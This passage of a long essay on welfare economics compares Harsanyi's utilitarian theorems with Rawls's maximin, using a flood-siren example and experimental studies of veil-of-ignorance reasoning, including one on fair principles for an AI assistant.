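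Mongin argues that the first justification is too weak. Many Bayesians think that a person who knows nothing may hold any consistent set of probabilities. An observer who assigned probability 1/2 to being Ana and 1/4 each to being Ben and Eva would value the siren at 19.1 and silence at 19.0, so would sound the siren. Mongin proves a version of the theorem in which observers have their own probabilities. Each observer maximises a weighted sum of utilities, with weights that are usually unequal and can differ between observers.

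The second justification does give equal weights, but only by assuming them. Mongin complains that this makes the argument much less interesting, because equal weights were part of what it seemed to derive.

The moral justification still seems the better one. No evidence bears on an imaginary lottery, so the observer who favours Ana has not misjudged any facts. The observer is wrong because favouring Ana is unfair to Ben and Eva. But then self-interest does not produce the equal weights, and Harsanyi's argument shows only that, if we already accept that everyone counts equally, we have a reason to average people's utilities rather than combine them in some other way.

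### Rawls's alternative

The philosopher John Rawls rejected the averaging too. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he imagined people who must agree on principles for the main institutions of their society from an "original position", behind a "veil of ignorance" that hides their social position, talents and particular interests. Rawls thought they should not use probabilities, because nothing they know about their society supports assuming an equal chance of being anyone. They also have to justify their choice to other people, including their descendants, and he thought this would be harder if they had taken a risk based on guessed probabilities.

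Rawls recommended the *maximin* rule, which compares options by their worst possible results. Behind the veil, this means judging institutions by how well the worst-off people do under them. Rawls did not intend the rule for decisions as small as a flood warning, but we can use the valley to illustrate it. Eva is the worst off under either policy, with 12.4 if the siren sounds and 12 if it doesn't, so maximin favours the siren. To reach this answer, we have to identify the worst-off person but not measure how much Ben loses.

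Rawls's deeper objection to utilitarianism was that it does not take seriously the distinction between persons. A person can sensibly accept a bad year in return for several good ones, because the same person gets both. If the valley chooses silence, Ben sleeps well and Eva faces more danger, and his gain does not compensate her. The observer sees silence as a good bet because the observer might be Ben, but Eva never agreed to the bet and had no chance of being Ben.

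Harsanyi replied with cases in which maximin leads to bad decisions. In one, you live in New York and can choose between a dull job there and an excellent one in Chicago, which you can only reach by plane. Maximin rules out the Chicago job, however safe the flight, because the worst possible result is death in a crash, and it would rule out crossing a street for the same reason.

Harsanyi also denied that anyone can avoid using probabilities. If you choose to receive $100 if a candidate wins rather than $100 if the candidate loses, your choice implies that you think the candidate has at least an even chance of winning. Similarly, someone who chooses by maximin behind the veil acts as if they were almost certain to be the worst-off person, and Harsanyi saw no justification for such pessimism.

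The first reply is weaker than it looks because travellers know that planes rarely crash, whereas Rawls defended maximin for choices where people have no basis for estimating the chances, care little about what they might gain above a secure minimum, and could face intolerable results. The second reply works against anyone who accepts the axioms of expected utility for this choice, but Rawls did not accept them.

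Harsanyi's best example challenges the results of maximin rather than the reasoning behind it. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. Giving priority to the worst off means treating the patient with cancer. Rawls answered in 1974 that maximin was meant for large-scale questions, not for how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi pointed out that a health service faces the same choice with hundreds of thousands of patients, and asked how many people must be involved before the principles of morality change. Rawls's reply seems inadequate, since it is hard to believe that the smallest benefit to the worst off should outweigh any benefit to other people.

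Averaging also has awkward results. Harsanyi conceded that, with reasonable-looking utility functions, utilitarianism could require a society to save more than half its income for future generations. He thought more realistic functions would solve this problem. Rawls's rule for institutions, the difference principle, would require no saving if later generations were going to be richer anyway.

Harsanyi answered only part of Rawls's objection about the separateness of persons. Rawls had argued that sacrificing one person's interests because someone else would gain more treats the first person merely as a means. Harsanyi replied that treating people as means is using their bodies or abilities for others' benefit, which is different from denying them a resource they had no prior right to. That seems correct, but Eva still gets nothing in return for the extra danger. Maximin has the same problem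 in reverse, since it takes 2 from Ben to give Eva 0.4 without compensating him. The separateness of persons is a good reason to demand a justification for every such trade, but it does not determine which trades are justified.

According to a summary of Moehler's *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (2018), people often mistake the disagreement for a technical one about decision theory. Rawls's model represents autonomy and reciprocity as well as impartiality, while Harsanyi's represents an ideal of impersonality. This explains why neither could refute the other with decision theory alone. Harsanyi's rule is hard to reject if we think of a just society as a good gamble for someone who might be anyone, but the gamble looks irrelevant if we think of a just society as terms that each person could accept from the others.

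### Whose attitude to risk?

Even if we accept the gamble, we still have to decide how cautious the observer should be. Ana, Ben and Eva face a real risk from the river. The observer also faces an imaginary risk, of being Eva instead of Ana. Harsanyi merges the two into one lottery. In 1968 the economist Prasanta Pattanaik objected that this would "combine attitudes to risk of more than one person". Acceptance requires the observer to respect Ana's own caution about floods, but nobody in the valley has an attitude to the risk of being born as someone else.

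Grant, Kajii and colleagues (2009), in *Generalized Utilitarianism and Harsanyi's Impartial Observer Theorem*, a draft of a paper published the next year, worked out what follows if we keep the two risks apart. They call the imaginary lottery over identities "accidents of birth" and the real lotteries that people face "life chances". They keep acceptance, but apply the independence axiom more narrowly, so that individuals satisfy it for life chances and the observer satisfies it for accidents of birth. Provided that people never all agree on which of two lotteries is better, the observer then maximises

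(1/n) × φ<sub>1</sub>(U<sub>1</sub>) + (1/n) × φ<sub>2</sub>(U<sub>2</sub>) + … + (1/n) × φ<sub>n</sub>(U<sub>n</sub>).

(The theorem also allows unequal chances.) Each U is a person's own expected utility, and each φ (phi) is an increasing function that converts it to the observer's scale. If every φ is a straight line, this is Harsanyi's rule. If a φ flattens out at higher values, the observer cares more about improving that person's prospects when those prospects are poor than when they are good.

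The shape of φ can change the decision about the siren. A second observer starts from the same table but squares each person's shortfall from 25 before averaging, and wants the average to be as low as possible. This amounts to using −(25 − U)² as φ. With the siren, the shortfalls are 3, 5 and 12.6, and their squares average 64.3. With silence, they are 4, 3 and 13, and their squares average 64.7, so this observer would sound the siren. Raising the shortfalls to higher powers would give more weight to the largest one, and in the limit the observer would consider only the worst-off person, as Rawls recommended.

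The second observer respects Ana's, Ben's and Eva's preferences as fully as the first, but is more afraid of turning out to be Eva. When asked the earlier question about a quiet night as Eva, this observer would insist on an 84% chance of being Ana, not 60%. Under Harsanyi's method, that answer would mean that Eva's life is better than the first observer thought, and her quiet night would score 21 instead of 15. But the second observer might only dislike the gamble more.

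Grant and colleagues show that the same distinction matters for fairness. Suppose that a shelter has one place left, and that Ana and Ben want it equally. An observer with an equal chance of being either person has a half chance of getting the place whether the warden gives it to Ana or tosses a coin, so Harsanyi's observer is indifferent. The second observer prefers the coin because it lowers the average squared shortfall. If having the place is worth 25 and missing it is worth 0, giving it to Ana produces shortfalls of 0 and 25, whose squares average 312.5. The coin gives each person an expected utility of 12.5, and therefore a shortfall of 12.5, so the average square is only 156.25. Harsanyi thought the coin unnecessary, since "the great lottery of (pre-)life" had already given every child an equal chance of being anyone. But that lottery is imaginary, whereas a coin toss would give Ben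 an actual chance of the place.

The functions can also differ between people. If Ana is more comfortable with risk than Ben, the observer may prefer to face the coin toss as Ana. An observer who keeps the risks apart won't always prefer the coin toss. If everyone hates uncertainty but the observer hardly minds it, the observer may prefer a society in which people know their fates from birth.

Harsanyi can insist that a rational chooser should treat equal chances alike, whether they determine who you are or what you get. This is a natural extension of the independence axiom and is enough to bring back simple averaging, but it is an extra assumption about the observer. Even if Ana, Ben and Eva satisfy all the axioms in their own choices, and the observer accepts everything they prefer, the observer could still treat the two kinds of risk differently. Choosing how cautious to make the observer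 means choosing how much priority to give people who are badly off, which is a moral choice that we cannot settle by studying anyone's actual gambles.

### Whose tastes?

Acceptance lets the observer compare two situations for the same person, but not decide whether a warned flood as Ana is better than a quiet night as Eva. Mongin recalls Amartya Sen's example of a devout Muslim eating pork and a devout Hindu eating beef. The observer can use each person's tastes to judge how bad the meal is for that person, but comparing the two cases requires a point of view that covers both.

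Harsanyi tried to base this point of view on psychology. He reasoned that if I had your biology and life history, I would presumably have your preferences too. Because the same laws of psychology apply to everyone, he inferred that a single function gives the utility anyone would get from any situation, given the causes that had shaped them. An observer who knew enough could then compare lives without relying on personal taste.

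In 1993 the philosopher John Broome replied that a cause of preference is not an object of preference. A strict upbringing may cause someone to value order, but that is different from having a preference about whether to have had a strict upbringing. When the observer compares Ana's life with Eva's, the comparison includes the causes that shaped Ana and Eva, so those causes are objects of the observer's preference. But other causes have shaped the observer, so two observers with different histories might rank the same lives differently.

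Mongin reaches a similar conclusion by adapting a fable by La Fontaine. A rich, worried banker would rather be a poor, light-hearted shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be the banker. Even if each understood the other's life perfectly and could predict everything the other would choose, they would still disagree about which life to prefer, and psychology would not show that either was mistaken.

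A defender could drop preferences and say that the observer compares facts about how well off people are. Mongin thinks this is the more promising way to get observers to agree. But the defender would then have to explain what makes a person well off and why we should average it, and the theorem about preferences could no longer justify either answer. As long as the argument concerns preferences, Spencer can ask the same question about the observer that he asked about the loss function.

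### What people choose behind a veil

Rawls and Harsanyi both made claims about what rational people would choose if they did not know who they were. The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer put small groups of students in roughly that position. They had each group discuss several principles for distributing income and agree on one before chance assigned each student to an income class. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues note in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles of justice* (2023) that this research found support for "hybrid" principles, which guarantee everyone a minimum and then aim for a high total. A guaranteed minimum is a natural compromise for people who fear the worst position but will not sacrifice everything else to improve it.

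Weidinger and colleagues recruited 2,508 people in five online studies and analysed the answers of 2,101. Each participant played a game in which four players harvested trees for money from fields that ranged from sparse to dense. The other three players were really computer programs. Each participant chose one of two rules for an AI assistant: help the players with the worst fields, or maximise the total harvest by helping those with the best. Some participants knew which field they had, while others chose behind a veil of ignorance, without knowing.

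In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, though the estimate was imprecise. In the next three, they were between 2.2 and 4.5 times as high. In the fifth, where participants saw the rules labelled "Principle A" and "Principle B" and saw their effects only in charts, the veil made no significant difference.

The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same rule again. They were most interested in people who now stood to gain by switching. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen behind the veil to help the worst off kept to that choice, compared with 30% of those who had made it knowing their position. Among people who had chosen to maximise the harvest, 29% of those who chose behind the veil kept to their choice, compared with 33% of those who knew their position.

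Most people behind the veil chose to help the worst off, which seems to support Rawls. Harsanyi's theory could also explain this, because it concerns average utility, not average harvests, and an extra pound can be worth more to someone who has less. But the harvest bonus was at most £1.50, too little for this to matter much. Someone concerned only with their own expected bonus should have chosen the largest total harvest.

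Many participants seem to have been thinking about fairness instead. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, while their attitude to risk accounted for only 6.5%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because people explained their choices after making them, and someone who has just helped the worst off is likely to call it fair. Still, in an earlier experiment by Hannah Schildberg-Hörisch, which Weidinger and colleagues cite, participants behind a veil gave more priority to the worst off when their decision affected other people than when it affected only themselves.

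If so, these experiments do not directly test either theory. Rawls's parties and Harsanyi's observer pursue their own interests, and the veil is supposed to turn that self-interest into impartiality. Participants who bring their own sense of fairness behind the veil have already answered part of the moral question. Even a perfect test would show only how people choose. Harsanyi's conclusion follows from his assumptions whether or not anyone satisfies them, so a volunteer who prefers a guaranteed minimum may be making a mistake or have a good reason to reject one of the assumptions. As Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge, such evidence can inform a normative debate without settling it.

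Other experiments seem to favour Harsanyi. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, used the dilemma in which pushing one person off a footbridge would stop a runaway trolley and save five others. They first asked some participants what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six, so that pushing gave them a five in six chance of living. These participants were then more likely than others to approve of pushing in the ordinary dilemma. The researchers found similar effects for a medical dilemma, a real donation to charity and a policy for self-driving cars.

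In one of the car studies, 735 participants considered a choice between killing one passenger and killing nine pedestrians. One group imagined an equal chance of being each of the ten people, while the comparison group imagined a nine in ten chance of being the passenger. Both groups had to think about probabilities, so that does not explain why the first group gave more utilitarian answers.

These results don't help us choose between Harsanyi and Rawls. The instructions stated that the chances were equal, an assumption Rawls rejected. The two theories also recommend the same action on the footbridge. Someone dies either way, so the worst outcome is equally bad. Under Rawls's tie-breaking rule, we then compare the second-worst-off person in each case, who lives only if someone pushes.

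The same is true of *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, a study that Huang, Bernhard and colleagues ran with 414 people during the COVID-19 pandemic and repeated with 1,276. Participants considered a hospital with one ventilator left, where a 65-year-old has arrived just before a 25-year-old and whoever gets the ventilator will live to 80. Some participants first imagined having an even chance of being either patient. Giving the ventilator to the younger patient produces more expected years of life, as Harsanyi would want, and also avoids the worst result, dying at 25.

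The ventilator study does test whether the exercise makes people less partial, with encouraging results. Older participants tended to oppose favouring the younger patient if they had not done the exercise, and to support it if they had.

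## Fourth view: a weighted sum of everyone's preferences

Harsanyi's second argument doesn't use the imaginary lottery over identities. In 1955 he proved that if a group ranks options as consistently as a rational individual, and follows its members' preferences whenever they all agree, it must rank options by a weighted sum of their utilities. He thought we learn less about the nature of morality from this theorem than from the impartial observer, but that the theorem needs much weaker assumptions. On this view, a loss function for public use should represent a weighted sum of everyone's preferences.

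### The aggregation theorem

The theorem assumes that each member's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and that the group's preferences do too. It also assumes the Pareto condition: if everyone prefers x to y, so does the group, and if everyone is indifferent, so is the group. Let u<sub>1</sub> to u<sub>n</sub> be von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities for the members, and W one for the group. Then there are fixed weights k<sub>1</sub> to k<sub>n</sub> such that, for every option,

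W = k<sub>1</sub> × u<sub>1</sub> + k<sub>2</sub> × u<sub>2</sub> + … + k<sub>n</sub> × u<sub>n</sub> + a constant.

The "group" can be a single person. In Harsanyi's approach, as d'Aspremont and Mongin (2008) explain in *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, W represents the moral preferences of any individual who takes up a moral point of view. That individual's personal preferences are separate and count as one u among the others. So there is a chooser, as in the other three views, but the theorem limits what that chooser can prefer.

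We can see why the theorem holds by going back to the shelter with one place left. This time the place is a bunk that Ana and Ben both want, and we assume for now that neither cares what happens to the other.

| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: Ana has the bunk all night | 1 | 0 |
| *b*: Ben has the bunk all night | 0 | 1 |
| *c*: each has it for half the night | 0.5 | 0.5 |
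| *z*: the bunk stays empty | 0 | 0 |
| *x*: the warden finds a second, worse bed | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Set the group's utility for *z* at 0. Now take a lottery with an even chance of *x* or *z*. It is worth 0.3 to Ana and 0.4 to Ben. A different lottery, with a 30% chance of *a*, a 40% chance of *b* and a 30% chance of *z*, is also worth 0.3 to Ana and 0.4 to Ben. Since both of them are indifferent between the two lotteries, the group must be too. The group's utility for a lottery is its expected utility, so

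0.5 × W(*x*) = 0.3 × W(*a*) + 0.4 × W(*b*).

Doubling both sides gives W(*x*) = 0.6 × W(*a*) + 0.8 × W(*b*). This is a weighted sum of Ana's and Ben's utilities for *x*, and the weights are the group's utilities for *a* and *b*. We could do the same for any other option.

The general proof works without such convenient outcomes. If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its utility for an option can depend only on the list of the members' utilities. When two lotteries are mixed, each member's utility for the mixture is the average of their utilities for the two lotteries, weighted by the mixing probabilities. The group's utility must average in the same way. Only a weighted sum of the members' utilities, plus a constant, satisfies this for every mixture.

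### No extra credit for equality

Sharing the bunk (*c*) is worth 0.5 to Ana and 0.5 to Ben, and so is a fair coin toss between *a* and *b*. Both are indifferent between *c* and the coin toss, so the group must be too, which puts W(*c*) exactly halfway between W(*a*) and W(*b*). The group can therefore never rank *c* above both *a* and *b*, even though *c* is the only one of the three that treats Ana and Ben equally. If the weights are equal, *a*, *b* and *c* all tie.

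This conflicts with a common view about equality. *Measure of Morality* (Wei, 2026) considers a choice between utilities of (5, 1) and (3, 3). The unweighted sum is 6 in both cases, but Wei argues that any egalitarian should prefer the second because it is more equal.

It also rules out the optional term in Keeney and Raiffa's method that multiplies Ana's utility by Ben's. The product is 0.25 for *c* but 0 for the coin toss, which always leaves one of them with nothing. A supra decision maker who used this term would prefer *c* to the coin toss even though Ana and Ben are both indifferent between the two, which would violate the Pareto condition.

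A defender of the theorem can ask whom the group would help by preferring *c*, since neither Ana nor Ben sees any advantage in it. An egalitarian can answer that the toss will certainly leave one of them without a bed, and that this is bad even if neither minds the risk. The egalitarian then has to reject the Pareto condition or deny that a group's preferences must obey the same rules as one person's.

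The theorem still allows the group to prefer sharing. If Ana and Ben would each rather have half the night for certain than gamble on all of it, *c* might be worth 0.7 to each, and it would then have a higher sum than either *a* or *b* under equal weights. An equal division of money can also produce the highest sum if an extra pound is worth more to someone who has less. But the group cannot prefer equality for a reason that none of its members shares.

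### What the weights depend on

The theorem shows that weights exist but doesn't determine them. The indifference half of the Pareto condition even allows negative weights. A group with the utility function W = u<sub>A</sub> − u<sub>B</sub> is indifferent whenever Ana and Ben both are, yet it counts every benefit to Ben as a loss. The other half of the condition rules this out, as long as everyone ranks at least one pair of options in the same order.

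Weights of zero are still possible. If Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is 0, the group does what Ana wants, which never goes against a unanimous preference. The *strong Pareto* condition rules this out by requiring the group to prefer x to y if at least one person prefers x and nobody prefers y. Ben's weight then has to be positive, but it could be one in a million.

The weights may not be unique either. Suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are the only outcomes. Ana's and Ben's utilities then always add up to 1, so weights of 3 and 1 produce the same ranking as weights of 2 and 0, and we cannot tell whether the group cares about Ben a little or not at all. D'Aspremont and Mongin describe a condition that solves this problem: for each person, there must be a pair of lotteries between which only that person has a preference. Adding the empty bunk is enough here, because only Ana has a preference between *a*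 and *z*, and only Ben between *b* and *z*.

Equal weights are harder to justify. d'Aspremont and Mongin get them from an *anonymity* condition, which requires the group to be indifferent if two people swap utilities. This condition only makes sense if the same number means the same thing for both people, even though it sounds like a minimal requirement of fairness. In the valley, adding Ana's and Ben's losses gives a threshold of 0.25 for sounding the siren. If we first multiply Ben's losses by ten, which changes none of his choices, the threshold rises to about 0.37. Both sums use equal weights, so someone has to choose the units before anonymity can determine the threshold.

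This is why the theorem supports everyday policy analysis less than people often suppose. Economists commonly estimate how preferences vary across a population and then take the average utility. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) point out in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* that Harsanyi's argument justifies *some* weighted average, but that the weights may be unrelated to each group's share of the population.

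An example with two groups of equal size and two policies illustrates the problem. Everyone's utility for the second policy is 0. In one group, 90% have a utility of 1 for the first policy and 10% have −1. In the other, 30% have 1 and 70% have −1. Adding the two groups' averages gives 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, so the first policy wins. If the second group's preferences are three times as intense, its average becomes −1.2, the total is −0.4 and the second policy wins. Each person would make the same choices in either case, so data on choices can't show which total is right.

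### When the group is only roughly fair to its members

Real officials probably don't satisfy the Pareto condition exactly, but the theorem still holds approximately if they come close. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) proves this for a weaker condition: if everyone finds x at least as good as y, the group's utility for x may be lower than its utility for y by at most a small number ε. The group meets this condition if and only if some weighted sum of individual utilities, with no negative weights, stays within ε/2 of the group's utility for every option.

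Suppose a group values the empty bunk at 0, *a* and *b* at 0.9, and sharing at 1, because it likes equality a little. It prefers sharing to the coin toss by 0.1, although Ana and Ben are indifferent. A sum that gives each of them a weight of 0.95 is never off from the group's utility by more than 0.05, which is half of that 0.1. But the sum is 0.95 for *a*, *b* and *c* alike, while the group prefers *c*. So a sum that is close to the group's utility can still lead to a different decision when options are nearly tied.

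The result is reassuring if officials are merely careless, but not if they are egalitarian. A group that valued *a* and *b* at only 0.2 would prefer sharing to the coin toss by 0.8, and the best weighted sum would then be wrong by as much as 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Nascimento also relaxes only the Pareto condition, so the group must still satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms perfectly.

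### Adding up choices instead of utilities

Averages can hide who wins and who loses. Applied economists often measure the effect of a price change by its *compensating variation*, the most money one could take from a person after the change without leaving them worse off than before. If a change is worth £100 to one household and costs four others £10 each, the average is a gain of £12 but the median is a loss of £10. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey cite an argument by Backus and colleagues that using the average effectively gives more weight to people with high incomes. They also show that, in a widely used model of demand, the median effect of a price rise is never better than the average if people's spending depends strongly enough on wealth.

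Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey prove, however, that a ranking based on the median violates Harsanyi's Pareto condition as soon as we extend it to lotteries in a minimally sensible way. They therefore propose adding up people's choices instead of their utilities, which avoids the need for a common unit of utility. In their example, 90% of one group and 30% of the other would choose the first policy, so a planner who gives the groups equal weight chooses it with 60% probability. The median compensating variation is the payment that would make such a planner equally likely to choose the old prices or the new ones. One can also use a stricter standard, such as requiring that three quarters of people gain.

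Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey are right that the median can reveal losses that the average conceals. But if three households gain £1 each and two lose £1,000 each, the median is a gain of £1, which conceals the two losses. The rule behind the median also ignores how much people care. With the forecast at 0.20, Ana wants the siren and Ben wants silence, so a planner who gave them equal weight would toss a coin, even if Ana were in mortal danger and Ben merely disliked the noise. We may be unable to measure such differences precisely, but that seems a poor reason to ignore them.

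### Which preferences go into the sum?

The theorem works for any preferences that satisfy the axioms, including mistaken and malicious ones, but Harsanyi did not want to count them all. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* he takes a position close to Railton's and counts the preferences people would have if they knew the relevant facts. He concedes in a note that we can only judge those preferences by the best information *we* have, so people who disagree about the facts will attribute different informed preferences to the same person.

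Harsanyi also argued in 1977 that the sum should leave out sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He thought that our duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person could never oblige us to help them hurt another. He excluded only the malicious part of someone's personality from the moral community, not the whole person.

In the siren example, suppose Ben has come to hate Ana, and enjoys the thought of her flooded kitchen so much that his loss from a missed flood falls from 6 to 2. The threshold for the two of them then rises from 0.25 to 5/16, or about 0.31, so at a forecast of 0.30 the siren would stay silent because of Ben's spite. The Pareto condition doesn't prevent such results. If two feuding neighbours each enjoyed the other's losses enough, both might prefer a policy that ruined both of their houses, and the condition would then require the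 group to prefer it too. Excluding malice seems right, but the theorem's weighted sum would then no longer be a sum of the preferences people actually have.

Kindness can also distort the sum. Suppose instead that Ben feels no malice, and that Ana counts his losses at half the value of her own. Her loss from a false alarm rises from 1 to 3, and her loss from a missed flood from 9 to 12. Adding Ben's 4 and 6 gives totals of 7 and 18, and a threshold of 0.28. At a forecast of 0.27 Ana still wants the siren, since her own threshold is now 3/15, or 0.20. But the siren stays silent, because the sum counts Ben's losses one and a half times, once through him and half again through Ana. If Ana had counted only her own losses, the threshold would have been 0.25 and the siren would have sounded.

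Double counting does no harm if everyone cares about everyone else to the same degree. If Ben also counted Ana's losses at half the value of his own, both totals would be one and a half times their original values, and the threshold would return to 0.25. Uneven concern is the problem, because it gives people with many friends more weight than people with none.

For reasons like these, Harsanyi later wanted the social utility function to exclude all "external preferences", meaning preferences about how things go for other people. In a reply to Harsanyi, the economist Ng also argued strongly for ignoring people's concern for others where it does not affect their own welfare. If Ana lay awake worrying about Ben, her lost sleep would presumably still count.

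### Should a preference for equality count?

Economists usually go further and assume that people have only self-centred preferences. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski 2025) quotes the economist Marc Fleurbaey's explanation that the allocation of resources should not depend on how benevolent and malevolent feelings happen to be distributed. Manski treats the assumption as a way to simplify the analysis, but Fleurbaey's explanation also gives a moral reason for it, and the example of Ana's sympathy suggests that the reason is a good one.

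Manski thinks economists should nevertheless include people's actual preferences, and he concentrates on preferences about equity. Experiments have found that many people care about how others fare, and Manski quotes two economists, Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness, who ask whether economics isn't supposed to respect individuals' preferences. A social welfare function that ignores people's views on fairness may have little to do with the society it is meant to describe.

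One of Manski's models shows how such preferences could change a policy. Imagine that a town can afford flood barriers for only some of its houses, and chooses the houses at random. Let φ be the share of houses that get one, g the average benefit of having access to a barrier, and β the strength of people's dislike of unequal access. Leaving aside a further term for people who like access to be widespread, average utility changes by

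g × φ − β × φ × (1 − φ).

The second term is zero if nobody or everybody gets a barrier, and largest if half the houses do. With g at 1 and β at 4, protecting half the houses changes average utility by 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so if the town can afford only half, it should protect none. Protecting 80% changes it by 0.8 − 0.64 = 0.16, so if the town can afford 80%, it should protect that many. The best policy jumps from no barriers to as many as possible once the town can afford to protect more than 75% of the houses.

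Letting houses flood because people dislike inequality can be defended if every household has the same dislike. Each would then rather have no barriers than an even chance of getting one, so installing them would go against a unanimous preference. The policy is much harder to defend if the average of 4 comes from half the households at 8 and half at 0. The households at 0 would then lose an even chance of protection because of other people's opinions.

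To respect actual preferences consistently, we would also have to include unpleasant ones. Manski acknowledges that some people want more inequality, or favour discrimination against certain groups. If we leave these preferences out but keep the ones for equality, we are relying on a moral judgement that does not come from adding up preferences. It may also be hard to tell which preferences to leave out. Harsanyi would exclude envy, but someone who envies a neighbour's flood barrier and someone who objects to unequal access on principle could have the same β.

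Harsanyi distinguishes personal from moral preferences, and views about equality fit better among the moral ones. Ana's wish to keep her house dry is an interest that the sum should weigh. Her belief that the town should treat its residents equally is a view about *how* to weigh interests, so it seems odd to count it as another of her interests. If equality matters only because people want it, it would not matter in a society whose members, including the poorest, had learned to accept a rigid hierarchy. But moral preferences belong in W, and Harsanyi's theorem does not allow W to favour equality for its own sake. Someone who accepts the distinction and still values equality for its own sake therefore has to give up one of the theorem's assumptions.

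Even economists who agree with Manski lack the data to apply his view. One household's decision has almost no effect on how equal a town is, so people who care about equality may make the same market choices as people who don't. Manski suggests surveys that ask people to choose between hypothetical policies. Until such evidence exists, economists can check how much the best policy changes under different assumptions about what people want.

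### Who is on the list?

We also need to choose whose preferences to add, because the theorem takes that list as given. Suppose opening a sluice would keep Ana's and Ben's houses dry but flood a village across the border. If only Ana and Ben are on the list and both want the sluice open, the Pareto condition requires the group to open it. If we add even one villager who wants it shut, they no longer all agree, and the answer depends on the weights. Leaving the villagers off the list has the same effect as giving each of them a weight of zero, but it is easier to miss because no zero appears in the formula.

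The United States Constitution, from which Manski takes the phrase "general Welfare", refers to securing liberty to "ourselves and our Posterity". That seems to include future Americans and exclude foreigners. But as Manski notes, nobody can ask unborn people what they want. In studies of climate policy, economists instead choose a discount rate, which reduces the value of future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage a year. A million dollars of damage a century from now counts as about $370,000 today at a rate of 1%, and about $7,600 at 5%.

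The choice of discount rate can change which policy an economist recommends. In 2007 the economist Nicholas Stern used a relatively low rate and recommended deep and rapid cuts in emissions, while William Nordhaus used a higher one and recommended moderate and slower cuts. Part of the disagreement is factual, because an extra dollar will matter less to future people if they are richer than we are. But the rate can also include a judgement that future people's welfare counts for less because it comes later, and that judgement is a weight in the sum. Economists could ask people alive today how much weight future generations should get, but Manski reports that economists normally choose the rate themselves.

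Some policies also affect how many people there will be. The sum and the average of people's utilities always produce the same ranking when the population is fixed, but they can produce different rankings when it varies. For example, ten people with a utility of 5 each have a higher average but a lower total (50 against 54) than twelve people with a utility of 4.5 each. Harsanyi preferred the average. The theorem doesn't support either choice, because it assumes that the same people exist whatever the group chooses.

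With animals, the difficulty is that we have no utility function like the one we have for Ana. A cow can show which field it prefers, but we cannot ask it to compare a dry field with a 10% chance of drowning. We could count animals only through the preferences of people who care about them, but their protection would then depend on how many people cared. On Harsanyi's later view, they would get no protection this way, because concern for a cow is an external preference. Concern for the villagers or for future generations is also an external preference, so it would not protect them either. Anyone who excludes external preferences therefore has a strong reason to put everyone who matters on the list in their own right.

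Manski suggests that each person may have their own view about whose interests should count, including those of future generations and other forms of life. But we cannot settle the matter by consulting these views, since we would first have to decide whom to consult. If only Ana and Ben voted on whether to count the villagers' interests, the villagers would have no say.

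## Do choices between gambles show how well off a person is?

Harsanyi's two arguments both end in a sum of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which he took to be a total, or an average, of people's well-being. This would make him a utilitarian in the tradition of Jeremy Bentham, who wanted to add up how good or bad an act is for each person it affects. But the utilities come from choices between gambles, and it isn't obvious that such choices measure how well off anyone is. As *Lessons from economics* explains, economists use "utility" in two senses. In a social welfare function it usually means a person's well-being, while in the theory of choice it means a number that represents the person's preferences.

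### Sen and Weymark's objection

Amartya Sen argued in several papers of the 1970s and 1980s that Harsanyi had run the two senses together, and the economist John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. It has four steps:

1. Von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities represent a person's ranking of lotteries.
2. To add up well-being, we need to know *how much* better one outcome is than another for each person.
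3. The gaps between von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities tell us which gambles the person would accept. Nothing in the axioms makes them equal to the gaps in well-being.
4. Harsanyi has therefore shown that a group must maximise a sum of utilities, but not that it must maximise a sum of well-being.

Suppose the valley can afford one high flood wall, beside either Ana's house or Ben's, or two low walls. We assume for now that Ana's and Ben's utilities are in the same units.

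| | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total utility | Total if well-being is utility squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High wall for Ana | 8 | 1 | 9 | 65 |
| High wall for Ben | 1 | 8 | 9 | 65 |
| Two low walls | 5 | 5 | 10 | 50 |

The low walls have the highest total utility. But if each person's well-being is the square of their utility, the low walls have the lowest total well-being.

We can't find out from Ana's choices which of the last two columns to use. If we offer her either the low walls or a coin toss between the two high ones, she takes the low walls, because they have a utility of 5 for her and the toss has an expected utility of 4.5. If her well-being equals her utility, she has chosen the option with more expected well-being. If her well-being is the square of her utility, she has turned down an expected well-being of 32.5 for a certain 25, because she is cautious about risks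 to her well-being. She makes the same choice in both cases, as she would with any other gamble we could offer her.

Sen (1976), in *Welfare Inequalities and Rawlsian Axiomatics*, illustrated the point with an imaginary conversation. One speaker thinks that two people would have welfare levels of 10 and 0 in one state of society, and 5 and 2 in another. The speaker recommends the second state, although its total is lower, and still satisfies the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. The speaker's von Neumann–Morgenstern numbers, which already include the speaker's attitude to inequality, are 10 and 0 in the first state and 7 and 4 in the second, so the second has the higher sum, by 11 to 10. Sen complained that one can't settle whether utilitarianism is right by defining utilities so that "the only operation they are good for is addition".

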